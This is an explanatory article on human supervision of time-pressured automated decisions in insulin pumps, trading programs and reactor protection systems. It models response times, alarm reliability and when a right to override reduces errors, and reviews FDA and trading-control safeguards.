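# Human oversight of time-pressured automated decisions in medicine, finance and industrial control

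## What it means to supervise a decision made faster than a person can check

*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight of an automated decision as the work of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Hospitals, trading firms and power stations all rely on such people, but they also run machines that act faster than a person can check. According to the EDPS, human judgement helps in an unforeseen situation only if the operator has enough time to react and an interface that makes quick intervention possible.

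Whether a person has enough time to supervise a decision depends on how fast harm develops as well as how fast the machine acts, and these speeds can differ greatly. An insulin pump, a trading program and a reactor's shutdown system illustrate the difference.

### Three machines and the people who watch them

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and have to dose it themselves. An automated insulin delivery system takes over part of that work. A sensor under the skin sends glucose readings to a controller, which sets the pump. The system is a closed loop, meaning that it repeatedly measures, decides and acts without waiting for a person's approval. According to the FDA, the US medical-device regulator, one such system, the Omnipod 5, recalculates its insulin delivery every five minutes to reach a glucose target that the user picks between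 110 and 150 mg/dL. Tandem's Control-IQ also runs on a five-minute cycle. It predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and gives extra "correction" doses by itself, according to a summary of its FDA file by the consultancy Innolitics (2019).

Too much insulin lowers glucose over the following tens of minutes to hours, and a severe low can cause a seizure or unconsciousness. Controllers predict glucose over roughly similar periods, from half an hour for Control-IQ to up to six hours for another controller that Innolitics summarises. The supervisor is the wearer or a parent, who sees the current reading, its recent trend and any alarm, but sleeps for a third of the day. Today's systems also still need the user to announce meals and exercise, as Isaacs notes in *Diabetes Dialogue* (2026). Even the iLet, a pump that does not require the patient or doctor to work out a dose, needs the wearer to announce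 each meal and say whether it is usual, larger or smaller, according to Innolitics.

Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* lists the decisions a trading program makes: whether to place an order, when, at what price and in what quantity, and how to manage the order afterwards. EU law defines algorithmic trading broadly, as trading in which an algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026). Deloitte points out that automating one parameter is enough to meet this definition, even if a person intervenes elsewhere in the process.

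In automated trading, harm can build up in seconds. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a program that malfunctions and keeps repeating an order for 300 shares at $20. At 1,000 orders a second, a rate some programs could already exceed, it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes. No supervisor can read orders at that rate, so supervisors watch a summary of positions, volumes and alerts. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires monitoring by both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function that does not answer to that trader. It also requires an alert within five seconds of the relevant event, in which time the program in the SEC's example would place 5,000 orders worth $30 million.

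A reactor's protection system decides only whether to trip the reactor, which means shutting it down automatically. It compares measurements such as coolant pressure and neutron flux with fixed limits and trips the reactor when one of them crosses its limit. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, used the pressurised-water reactor as an example of very fast failure, which develops within a few seconds and without any earlier change in the plant to warn of it. By the time the operators have read the alarms and the positions of the control rods, the trip has usually happened.

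The reactor differs from the other two cases in which error matters most, as well as in speed. With the pump and the trading program, the main danger is that the machine does something wrong. The reactor's automated trip is a safeguard, so the worse error is for it not to happen. Giving a supervisor the power to block a trip may therefore increase the danger.

### Four forms of supervision

A person can supervise a machine by approving each action before the machine takes it, or by using a veto window, a fixed period in which to stop an action before it takes effect. The person can also watch the machine at work and intervene afterwards, or set limits in advance and let the machine act freely within them.

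Approval and the veto window both appear on a scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles by the engineers Sheridan and Verplank (1978). The scale has ten levels, from full human control to full computer control, whereas people had tended to describe systems as either automated or not. In a version reprinted by the aviation-safety library SKYbrary, the person does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4, the computer offers many options, then ranks them, then recommends one. Such systems are now called decision aids because a person makes the final decision. At level 5, the computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the recommendation before acting. At level 7 it acts and then reports, and at level 8 it reports only if asked. At level 10 it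 acts without regard to the person.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the step from level 5 to level 6 is a change of kind rather than of degree. An approval requirement means nothing happens until a person agrees, while a veto window lets a person stop a process that otherwise runs by itself. This is the difference that matters under time pressure, because if the person is too slow, a machine that needs approval stops, while one that is only subject to a veto carries on.

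People can monitor a system live or review its logs afterwards. A live monitor can stop a process that is still running, whereas someone who reads the logs later can only change how the system behaves from then on. In a closed loop, a live monitor can seldom undo an action but can often prevent the next one. Live monitoring therefore helps a lot when harm builds up over many small decisions, but very little when a single decision does all the damage.

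Baum and Laux use a car's automatic emergency brake as an example of limits set in advance. The brake acts too fast for anyone to correct, but a person who can adjust its sensitivity or trigger distance still has some control over it. They also require that somebody be able to revisit the limits based on how the system behaves, and they regard a setting that nobody can change again as design rather than supervision.

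| | Insulin pump | Trading program | Reactor trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | For some larger doses; impractical for the five-minute adjustments | Not for single orders | No |
| Veto window | Possible on paper; useless to a sleeping wearer | Only by giving up the speed | No; the delay is itself the danger |
| Watching and intervening afterwards | Yes | Yes, for orders not yet sent | Only for what follows the trip |
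| Setting limits in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The insulin pump allows the most human supervision. It makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, and nobody will approve them all, but the larger doses are few enough for a person to handle. The controller with the six-hour forecast adjusts background insulin by itself and prompts the user to confirm a correction dose, while Control-IQ gives the correction without confirmation. Both devices run on the same five-minute cycle, so speed alone did not determine whether the user has to confirm. Omnipod 5 users can also turn the automation off and return to a fixed programme.

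Setting limits in advance is the only form of supervision that all three machines allow. Innolitics describes an insulin algorithm that will not start until the patient and clinician have set a glucose target, the ratio of insulin to carbohydrate and how long a dose stays active. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*, the MiniMed 780G can suspend insulin when glucose falls below a preset threshold or when the system predicts that it will. In trading, the SEC responded to its own $720 million example with a check that blocks unintended orders before they reach the exchange. The reactor's limits are its trip settings. Engineers choose these months or years ahead, and the operator on shift hardly supervises the trip itself.

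### Available time and required time

Intervention succeeds only if the time required is shorter than the time available. The available time runs from the first sign of an error that a supervisor could notice to the moment harm can no longer be prevented. The required time is how long the supervisor needs to notice, diagnose, decide and act, plus how long the action takes to work. Modellers have expressed this comparison in formulas.

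Suppose an alarm wakes a pump wearer 30 minutes before glucose would reach a dangerously low level. The wearer takes ten minutes to wake fully and two to understand the alarm and find some juice, and the sugar needs perhaps 15 more to raise blood glucose. The required time is therefore 27 minutes, three less than the available time, so the wearer is safe. More than half of the required time is spent waiting for the sugar to work. Switching off the pump would have been quicker than finding juice, but it would have taken much longer to help because insulin already under the skin keeps acting for hours.

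Whether a person can stop the trading program in time depends on the harm. A single bad order executes within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to prevent, but a ruinous position takes longer to build. Suppose a firm can bear $60 million of unwanted shares. At the SEC's figures, a runaway program would buy that much in ten seconds. If the alert arrives after five, the trader has five seconds left to read it, work out which program is at fault and stop it. The argument for a preset limit on orders is that it requires none of these steps.

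With the reactor there may be no sign at all before the failure, so the available time can be close to nothing.

### When there is time and the supervisor still misses the error

People who have enough time to check an automated decision may still not check it properly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without adequately checking it against other evidence, as when a doctor accepts a program's reading of a scan without looking closely at the scan. Complacency is monitoring a machine less because one trusts it. For example, a pump wearer may stop looking at the glucose trace after months of good results.

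*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) uses examples of pilots to explain two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because the system recommended it. An omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no warning, as when a pilot on autopilot lets the aircraft drift off its altitude when no alert sounds, although the altimeter clearly shows a different altitude from the one in the flight plan.

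Researchers disagree about what causes automation bias. Some think people rely on the machine's output to save themselves the effort of looking for evidence, while others think people trust the machine more than its record warrants. Jovchevski and colleagues think both happen, and distinguish them by what the supervisor knew. In the weak form of the bias, which they regard as something like negligence, the supervisor never consults the contrary evidence. In the strong form, which they regard as deference, the supervisor has seen that evidence and follows the machine anyway. Some people make the opposite error and reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even where it outperforms them.

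Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if contrary evidence was within the person's reach, and they exclude cases in which the operator could not reasonably have had time to verify. Under this definition, a trader who fails to stop a program within five seconds is not biased, and neither is an operator who accepts a trip that was over before the alarm sounded. Training people to be more sceptical may help against bias, but it does not help someone who needs more time than is available.

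### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge explains why the required time tends to grow as automation improves. She argues that designers regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the rare and difficult cases that the designers could not work out how to automate, but no longer gets the daily practice that used to prepare people for them.

Operators of automated systems lose manual skill, especially the feel for when and how much to adjust, so a once-expert operator who takes over may make the process oscillate around its target. They also find it harder to recall knowledge of the plant that they rarely use, and they no longer have a current picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture, but someone who has to take over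 from an automatic system in a hurry must act without it.

Automation can also shorten the time available to intervene. A controller that compensates for a developing fault keeps the readings steady, which hides the trend until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

Watching for faults is no easier than taking over. People cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, so the plant needs automatic alarms, and somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. A computer that applies fully specified rules also does so faster than a person and weighs more factors, so a person cannot check in real time that it is following them correctly and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear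 how far that judgement can be trusted, and Bainbridge called the monitor's task "impossible".

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how much time there is to respond. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. A person can manage it if the process can wait several minutes. For failures that take seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost, and held that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, the plant should not be built. For failures between these speeds, operators may "buy time" with responses they have drilled on a realistic simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems get the least practice on the job, so they are the most expensive to train.

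Writers have extended the argument to AI agents, programs that work through many steps of a task with little human direction. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of these agents erodes the abilities needed to oversee them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adds that a user can keep reviewing and approving an agent's actions while paying only superficial attention.

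## Models of response time, alarms and overrides

The pump wearer who needed 27 minutes and had 30 was safe because both times were fixed. In practice both vary, because the same person wakes faster on some nights than on others and glucose falls at different speeds. Safety then depends on how often the required time will exceed the available time.

### The chance of being late

Suppose the available time, A, is known, and the required time follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This shape suits response times because none can fall below zero, most lie near a typical value and a few run very long. It depends on the median m and on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, which is larger when responses differ more from one another. The chance of being late is

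P(late) = 1 − Φ( ln(A/m) / σ )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose the median response time is 60 seconds and σ is 0.8. With 30 seconds available, the supervisor is late 81% of the time. With 120 seconds, Φ(ln(120/60)/0.8) = Φ(0.87) = 0.81, so the supervisor is still late 19% of the time. Twice the median is therefore a poor safety margin. Reducing lateness to 5% requires 224 seconds, and reducing it to 1% requires 386, more than six times the median.

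Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024) warn in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* that a single figure, such as a mean, can hide the risk that comes from differences between crews and conditions. In this example the mean required time is only 83 seconds, so a designer who compared averages would see nothing wrong with 120. Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, explains a newer US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) method that allows a distribution for both the required and the available time. The method adds the probability of running out of time to the probability of a mental error. Suh and Park (2020) also use two distributions to estimate how often operators would act too late in a severe reactor accident.

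If the available time is also lognormal, and independent of the required time, the same formula applies, with A as the median available time and σ as the square root of the sum of the two squared spreads. If the available time in the example has a σ of 0.5, the chance of being late rises from 19% to 23%. Chang recommends using a fixed available time for now, because there is little information on how it varies.

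Chang describes the spread of the required time by an error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median. This factor reached six in one set of simulator data, while two seemed a reasonable bound for long tasks. If the median is 60 seconds and 120 seconds are available, the supervisor is late 5% of the time with an error factor of two and 26% of the time with a factor of six. The spread was largest for control-room actions that take less than about 20 minutes, so typical times are least informative for the quickest tasks.

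### Time-reliability curves and their critics

A time-reliability curve plots the chance that operators respond too late against the time available. It is used in human reliability analysis, the branch of engineering that estimates how often operators will fail at a task, often for the risk models of nuclear plants. One common version, HCR/ORE, comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body for the power industry. According to the NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006), HCR/ORE uses the lognormal formula above only for diagnosis. Analysts first subtract the time the crew needs to carry out the action from the available time, and later add a separate probability that somebody turns the wrong switch or skips a step.

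The data come mostly from simulators. In an early programme, Oak Ridge National Laboratory recorded 24 groups of operators in ten exercises. EPRI ran its own experiments to test an older model, which had adjusted the curve for training, experience, stress and the quality of the control-room displays. The results supported none of the four adjustments, and EPRI dropped them. A simulator may not reproduce the stress of a real accident, so the results do not rule out an effect of stress. *A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model* (1990) had already found that simulator timings agreed with the older model's basic framework, but that the model's results depended heavily on which type of behaviour the analyst chose.

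The NRC's reviewers objected that EPRI's evidence for the lognormal shape was proprietary, so outsiders could not check it. That objection is now weaker because Pacific Northwest National Laboratory later analysed the EPRI response times at the NRC's request, and NRC staff analysed further data from the Halden research simulator in Norway. According to Chang, lognormal curves generally fitted better than the alternatives. The shape may not hold for smaller units of work, as *Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis* tested 13 distributions on elementary operator steps and identified several that fit. There is also little data on tasks outside the main control room.

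A more serious criticism is that the curve accounts for no cause of failure except lack of time. In the illustrative case, 20 minutes of available time gives a failure probability of about 1 in 11,000, but a crew that has misread the situation may still be wrong after 20 minutes. EPRI warned that extending the curve to slow tasks could be "extremely optimistic" and offered a separate method for them, based on causes of error such as misleading instruments and unclear procedures.

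Simulators cannot easily test such small probabilities. In *Extracting Human Reliability Information from Data Collected at Different Simulators*, Massaiu (2014) cites studies from the late 1980s that found no significant deviation in 1,600 opportunities. That result is still statistically compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 530. Massaiu also cites the psychologist Neville Moray, who argued that no single failure probability can apply in every context.

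Massaiu's own data show how much response time depends on context. Fourteen crews had to identify and isolate a steam generator with a ruptured tube. In the plain version, they had 20 minutes and took 15.5 on average, though the slowest took 21.5. In another version, a steam line broke at the same time and the radiation readings were missing. The crews had 25 minutes but took 27 on average, and the slowest took 45. Analysts with detailed information about the plant and the crews had made conflicting predictions for this harder version. One team thought failure certain because time was too short, while another treated the available time as nominal.

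The time a crew needs and the time it has available may also depend on each other. When a plant loses the water supply to its steam generators, the crew must trip the reactor quickly to preserve the remaining water. In Massaiu's data, the fastest crews then had about 90 minutes to start emergency cooling before core damage, while a crew that took 51 seconds to trip the reactor had less than 30 minutes. A model that treats the two times as independent will therefore underestimate how often slow crews fail. A time-reliability curve is more useful for estimating how often crews act too late than for estimating failures from all causes.

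### How accuracy grows with inspection time

A supervisor who answers in time can still be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong after a brief look. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of judgement from noisy evidence, can model this. According to the encyclopedia OECS, the theory separates how well a person can tell two states of the world apart from how cautious the person is about giving one answer or the other. The first, called sensitivity and written d', is the distance between the average evidence in the two states, measured in standard deviations. When d' is zero, the person can only guess.

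One simple model lets sensitivity rise quickly at first and then level off:

d'(t) = L(1 − exp(−b(t − t0)))

Here t0 is the time before any useful evidence reaches the person, b is the rate of learning after that, and L is the highest sensitivity the person can reach. If the two states are equally common and the person favours neither answer, accuracy is Φ(d'/2).

An illustrative supervisor has an L of 3, a b of 0.5 per second and a t0 of 0.5 seconds. After 2 seconds, d' is 1.58 and accuracy is 79%. After 10 seconds, d' is 2.97 and accuracy is 93%, close to this person's maximum. If a decision aid is right 92% of the time, the supervisor needs about six seconds to match it. With less time than that, it is rational to accept the aid's answer because it is more likely to be right than the supervisor's own.

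Checking also takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) weighs time saved against extra errors, using an experiment with management consultants. The experimenters deliberately chose a task beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time, while those with GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Using GPT-4 saved 11.5 minutes but raised the error rate by 24.5 percentage points, so it saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer later took less than about 47 minutes. Correcting a consultant's report may sometimes be that quick, but an insulin dose is much harder to reverse.

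If the supervisor and the aid make errors independently, each has information the other lacks, so the supervisor can do better by combining the two judgements than by choosing between them. If the aid shows how strongly its evidence favours one answer, the best combination has a sensitivity (d') equal to the square root of the sum of the two squared sensitivities. If the aid gives only a verdict, the best rule is to reject it when the supervisor's own evidence favours the opposite answer by more than 11.5 to one, the aid's ratio of right to wrong answers. The table applies both rules to the illustrative supervisor and a 92%-accurate aid.

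| Inspection time | Person's d' | Person alone | Person with the aid's verdict | Person with the aid's graded evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.66 | 63% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| 2 seconds | 1.58 | 79% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| 5 seconds | 2.68 | 91% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| 10 seconds | 2.97 | 93% | 97.0% | 98.0% |

With five seconds to respond, the person alone is slightly less accurate than the aid, but combining their judgments roughly halves the aid's errors. When the person has only one second, combining the judgments is barely more accurate than deferring to the aid.

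People are poor at combining their own judgement with an AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets, including ones on skin-cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. Those rates imply a sensitivity of only about 0.4 to the difference between good and bad advice.

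Berger and colleagues propose that a person and the AI each decide without seeing the other's answer, and that a second person break any tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases and adds to the required time, which is a drawback for fast decisions. The arrangement also did worse when the AI was wrong, by about 12 points. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, so it is less attractive where the AI's rare errors are the main danger.

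All of these gains shrink if the person and the machine make the same mistakes. Two judges who are each 92% accurate reach 97.7% together if their evidence is independent, but only 94.8% if it has a correlation of 0.5. People may also fail to notice the overlap and count the same evidence twice. In the model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person who does this still gains from any AI while the overlap is below one half. Above one half, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse than having no AI.

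### Why most alarms for rare events are false

The accuracy figures so far assume that both answers are equally common. Alarms usually watch for events that are rare, and then even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. For an illustrative alarm, suppose an event occurs in 1 of every 1,000 intervals. The alarm sounds in 99% of the intervals with an event and in 2% of those without. Over 100,000 intervals there will be 100 events and 99 true alarms. There will also be 99,900 uneventful intervals and 1,998 false alarms. Only 99 of the 2,097 alarms are true, or 4.7%. In general,

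P(event | alarm) = pS / (pS + (1 − p)F)

where p is the proportion of intervals with an event, S is the alarm's sensitivity in the everyday sense of the proportion of events it catches, and F is its false-alarm rate. The calculation assumes that these rates stay constant. It also counts an alarm as true if the event is real, whether or not anyone needs to do anything about it, so the share of actionable alarms may be lower still.

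Catching every event would raise the share of true alarms only from 4.7% to 4.8%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about 50%. Requiring two of the original detectors, with independent errors, to agree before the alarm sounds would make 71% of alarms true but would miss 2% of events instead of 1%.

A sensible supervisor takes these odds into account. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) derives the best threshold for responding from how common events are and what each outcome costs. If correct decisions cost nothing, the supervisor should respond when their own evidence favours an event by a ratio of more than

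β = [P(no event) / P(event)] × [cost of a needless response / cost of a missed event]

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) extends this to a person with an alarm, who should use one threshold when it sounds and another when it is silent. To set each threshold, the person replaces the general probability of an event with its probability given whether the alarm has sounded.

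In the example, the odds against an event are 999 to 1 before the supervisor knows whether the alarm has sounded. They fall to about 20 to 1 if it sounds and rise to about 98,000 to 1 if it stays silent. If a needless response is as bad as a missed event, the supervisor should act on an alarm only when their own evidence favours an event by more than 20 to 1. A supervisor whose own d' is 2, and whose evidence is independent of the alarm's, would then respond to 31% of true alarms. Ignoring most alarms can therefore be the supervisor's best policy, even though the designer meant every alarm to prompt a response.

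If a missed event is instead 100 times as bad as a needless response, the supervisor should act on an alarm unless their own evidence points against an event by at least five to one. They would then respond to 96% of true alarms and 42% of false ones. When the alarm is silent, they should still act only if their own evidence favors an event by nearly 1,000 to 1. A supervisor who relies on a good alarm will therefore make some omission errors even when weighing everything correctly.

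People seem to move their threshold in the direction the aid indicates, but not as far as they should, according to earlier research described in *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022). Reviewers may also check less when they expect errors to be rare. *Counting the Bandages* tested this with AI systems that reviewed drafts by other AI systems. The drafts had an error rate of 30%, and reviewers who had been told it was 3% did fewer lookups and let more errors through. The experiment did not involve people, but the result matches what the threshold formula predicts for any reviewer who wrongly believes that errors are rare.

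### When a right to override helps

A supervisor who can override a machine will reverse some wrong decisions and some right ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat this as a signal detection problem in which the signal is an error by the machine. They apply it to unfair decisions as well as inaccurate ones, although someone must first choose a standard of fairness for counting errors.

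Consider decisions with only two possible answers, so that reversing a wrong decision always makes it right. Let e be the proportion of decisions that the machine gets wrong, h the proportion of those that the supervisor reverses, and f the proportion of right decisions that the supervisor reverses. The errors that remain are

e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

In a hypothetical case, a machine errs in 2% of decisions, and its supervisor reverses 60% of the wrong decisions and 3% of the right ones. In 10,000 decisions, the machine makes 200 errors. The supervisor corrects 120 of these but also reverses 294 of the 9,800 right decisions. The 80 remaining errors and 294 new ones total 374, so oversight raises the error rate from 2% to 3.74%.

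The override right reduces errors only if eh is greater than (1 − e)f. At these rates of reversal, that requires the machine to be wrong more than 4.8% of the time. As machines improve, supervisors have to become better at recognising errors, or more reluctant to intervene, to remain useful. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reflects this in its most demanding standard for effective oversight, which requires the supervisor to reduce the risks from human intervention as well as those from the AI.

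Errors may have different costs, however. Let M be the cost of a machine error that stands and W the cost of a wrongful override. The right pays if the errors caught are worth more than the right decisions lost, that is, if ehM is greater than (1 − e)fW. Rearranged, the condition is

M/W > [(1 − e)/e] × [f/h]

In the example this is 49 × 0.05, or 2.45. The override right is worth having if a machine error does more than 2.45 times as much harm as a wrongful override, even though the right increases the number of errors. A supervisor who can halt a runaway trading program may easily meet that condition, since a needless halt usually costs far less than a ruinous position. The reverse holds for a supervisor who can block a reactor trip, since blocking a necessary trip usually does far more harm than allowing a needless one.

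The supervisor in the example recognises errors fairly well, but intervenes too readily for such an accurate machine. Reversing 60% of machine errors and 3% of right decisions implies a d' of 2.13, under the usual assumption that the evidence has equal spread in both states. If both kinds of error were equally harmful, the same person using the best threshold would catch only 22% of machine errors but reverse just 0.2% of right decisions. The error rate would then be 1.74%, lower than the machine's own. The original threshold would be best if a machine error were about 8.6 times as harmful as a wrongful override.

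Overall accuracy does not show where a supervisor has set the threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that two decision-aid designs can produce equal accuracy while leading users to demand different amounts of evidence and so make different kinds of error. Expertise did not protect people from this effect. Anyone evaluating an override right therefore needs to know h and f separately.

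Time pressure also affects whether allowing overrides is worthwhile. Suppose that the supervisor's ability to recognise machine errors grows with inspection time at the illustrative rate used earlier, and that the supervisor reverses 3% of correct decisions however long the inspection lasts. With two seconds to look, the supervisor catches 38% of machine errors, and allowing overrides is worthwhile if a machine error does at least 3.8 times as much harm as a wrongful override. With ten seconds, the supervisor catches 86% and this break-even ratio falls to 1.7. If a fifth of all overrides, right or wrong, come too late, the break-even ratio stays the same but the benefit falls by a fifth. Lateness may do more harm in practice if the difficult errors also take the longest to recognise.

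Taking control can cause losses even when the decision to do so is right. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) makes the threshold for a worthwhile override depend on the losses from switching control to the person and to the machine. The harder it is for the person to take over, the more inclined to intervene that person has to be before an override is worthwhile. The break-even condition can include a switching loss. If every override in the example adds a loss half as large as that of a wrongful reversal, the break-even ratio rises from 2.45 to about 4.2.

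### Several processes and one supervisor

In each of these models, the supervisor faces only one decision at a time. Real supervisors often watch several processes, and an alarm may have to wait while they deal with another. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can be used to estimate this delay. For example, the supervisor described earlier has a required time with a median of 60 seconds and a σ of 0.8. If alarms arrive at random, one every 165 seconds on average, and this supervisor deals with them in order, the supervisor is busy only half the time, but the average alarm waits about 79 seconds before anyone looks at it. The half that arrive while the supervisor is busy wait 157 seconds on average, which is longer than the 120 seconds available in the first example.

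Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review, so accuracy alone is not enough to plan staffing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's.

The models also hold the supervisor's abilities constant. If operators lose skill and knowledge of the plant through lack of practice, as Bainbridge argued, their median required time will grow and the highest accuracy they can reach will fall. The models also cannot capture harm that appears only across many decisions, such as unfair treatment of a group. Gaube and colleagues assign the task of detecting such harm to people who review data from days or weeks, separately from those who monitor decisions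 live.

The queueing calculation is optimistic for an industrial plant because it assumes that alarms arrive independently, when one fault can set off many alarms within a few seconds. Handling them in order of arrival may then be the wrong policy, and the supervisor has to use part of the available time deciding which to handle first.

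## How engineers divide authority between machines and people

Designers cannot make every supervisor fast enough, so they often decide in advance how much to rely on them. Under British nuclear guidance, designers assume that operators will do nothing useful for about the first half hour after a fault. Analysts of chemical plants commonly assume that an operator will fail to respond correctly to one alarm in ten. These figures are engineers' planning assumptions about what supervisors can do, and actual performance may differ.

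Many of these designs use staged authority, meaning that the power to act passes between machines and people under stated conditions. In a plant, a controller handles ordinary variation, an alarm brings in an operator when the controller cannot cope, and an automatic trip shuts the process down if the operator does not act. The last step is harder in medicine, because a machine cannot safely stop giving oxygen to a patient who needs it.

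### Handing a patient to a machine and back

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives non-binding guidance on closed-loop medical devices and takes much of its detail from the international standard IEC 60601-1-10. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2020), which publishes the standard, applies it to every type of controller, from simple linear ones to neural networks, and warns that classical software validation may not be enough for them.

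A machine that infuses an anaesthetic drug might estimate how deeply the patient is unconscious from an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Before its automated mode starts, the machine needs information about the patient, the equipment and the surroundings, which the FDA calls entrance criteria. These might include the patient's weight, the concentration of the drug and a clean EEG signal. A clinician may type in some of this information, and the machine may collect the rest from its own parts or from other devices.

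Dose limits constrain the loop once it is running. The FDA suggests limits on the rate of delivery, on how fast that rate can change and on the total dose over time, including any drug to which the body has not yet responded. A controller that did not account for this delay might keep adding drug while earlier doses were still taking effect. Other limits are meant to prevent specific disasters. For example, a controller of anaesthetic gases should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, roughly the share in ordinary air.

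The machine should also warn the clinician when it is nearing its limits, for example when an infusion has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the target. Because nothing has failed yet, the warning gives the clinician more time to respond than a fault alarm would.

When an automated mode ends, the clinician needs to know the state of the patient, the state of the device, and how much drug the patient has received. The FDA calls this information "exit criteria," so the term covers what the clinician is told at the handover as well as when the handover happens.

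If an electrode came loose, the machine could no longer measure its own effect, so it would enter a fallback mode, the state for a device that has detected a fault and stopped automatic control. In the FDA's example, a drug-delivery device with a disconnected sensor alerts the user and keeps delivering the drug at a predetermined rate. The display should show the amount of drug already given, the recent vital signs, the reason for the switch and how to fix the problem. Before automatic control restarts, the device should prompt the clinician to enter what they gave by hand, so that its limits on the total dose still work.

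A constant infusion gives the user time to respond, but how much depends on the patient. A rate that suits the patient when the electrode comes loose may be too low ten minutes later, when the surgeon makes a new incision. The FDA lets the manufacturer decide the number of minutes. The manufacturer should allow for the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls, and check that users can do what the fallback mode requires. If it instructs users to recognise a danger and intervene, it should also submit test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard.

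The guidance names four hazards that arise from how people use automation: complacency, automation bias, loss of situational awareness and skill degradation. Users who lose situational awareness no longer know the current state of the patient or device, and users whose skills degrade forget how to make decisions that the machine now makes for them. The FDA says manufacturers cannot always predict these errors until people use a device in realistic conditions. It therefore recommends recording how users respond to faults and fallback modes during clinical studies, and suggests that trainees experience failed alarms and their own complacency in practice sessions.

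The guidance also describes a medical version of Bainbridge's hidden trend. A device may keep a bleeding patient's blood pressure steady by giving more and more of a drug, so the low-pressure alarm never sounds and no nurse has to raise the dose and wonder why. The FDA's remedy is to display current and past doses, with an alarm if necessary, because the rising dose, not the blood pressure, now shows that the patient is getting worse.

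### From a single order to the whole market

Trading firms check the size and price of each order before sending it, but these checks might not have caught the runaway program in the SEC's example, because each of its orders was worth only $6,000 and the prices may have been normal.

A message throttle, which caps how many orders, changes and cancellations a program can send in a given period, would have slowed the program. With a cap of 100 orders a second, a tenth of the program's original rate, the trader would have had 95 seconds after the alert, instead of five, to stop the program before it bought $60 million of shares. The throttle does not distinguish good orders from bad ones, but it gives a person time to use the kill switch, which stops a trading system and usually cancels its open orders. Neither control can undo completed trades. A cap on the firm's total position could stop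 the program without anyone's help.

Exchanges add controls that apply to all traders. In the US, price bands limit how far each stock's price can move from its recent average, and market-wide circuit breakers pause all trading after a large fall.

| Control | Who or what triggers it | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order size and price limits | The firm's software | The firm chooses | Blocks the order |
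| Message throttle | The firm's or exchange's software | The firm or exchange chooses | Delays or blocks further messages |
| Kill switch | A trader, risk staff or an automatic limit | The firm chooses | Stops the system and usually cancels open orders |
| Single-stock price band | A quote that stays at the band for 15 seconds | 5% for larger US stocks above $3; 10% for most others above $3 | Five-minute pause |
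| Market-wide circuit breaker | A fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous close | 7%, 13% and 20% | 15-minute halt at 7% and 13%; no more trading that day at 20% |

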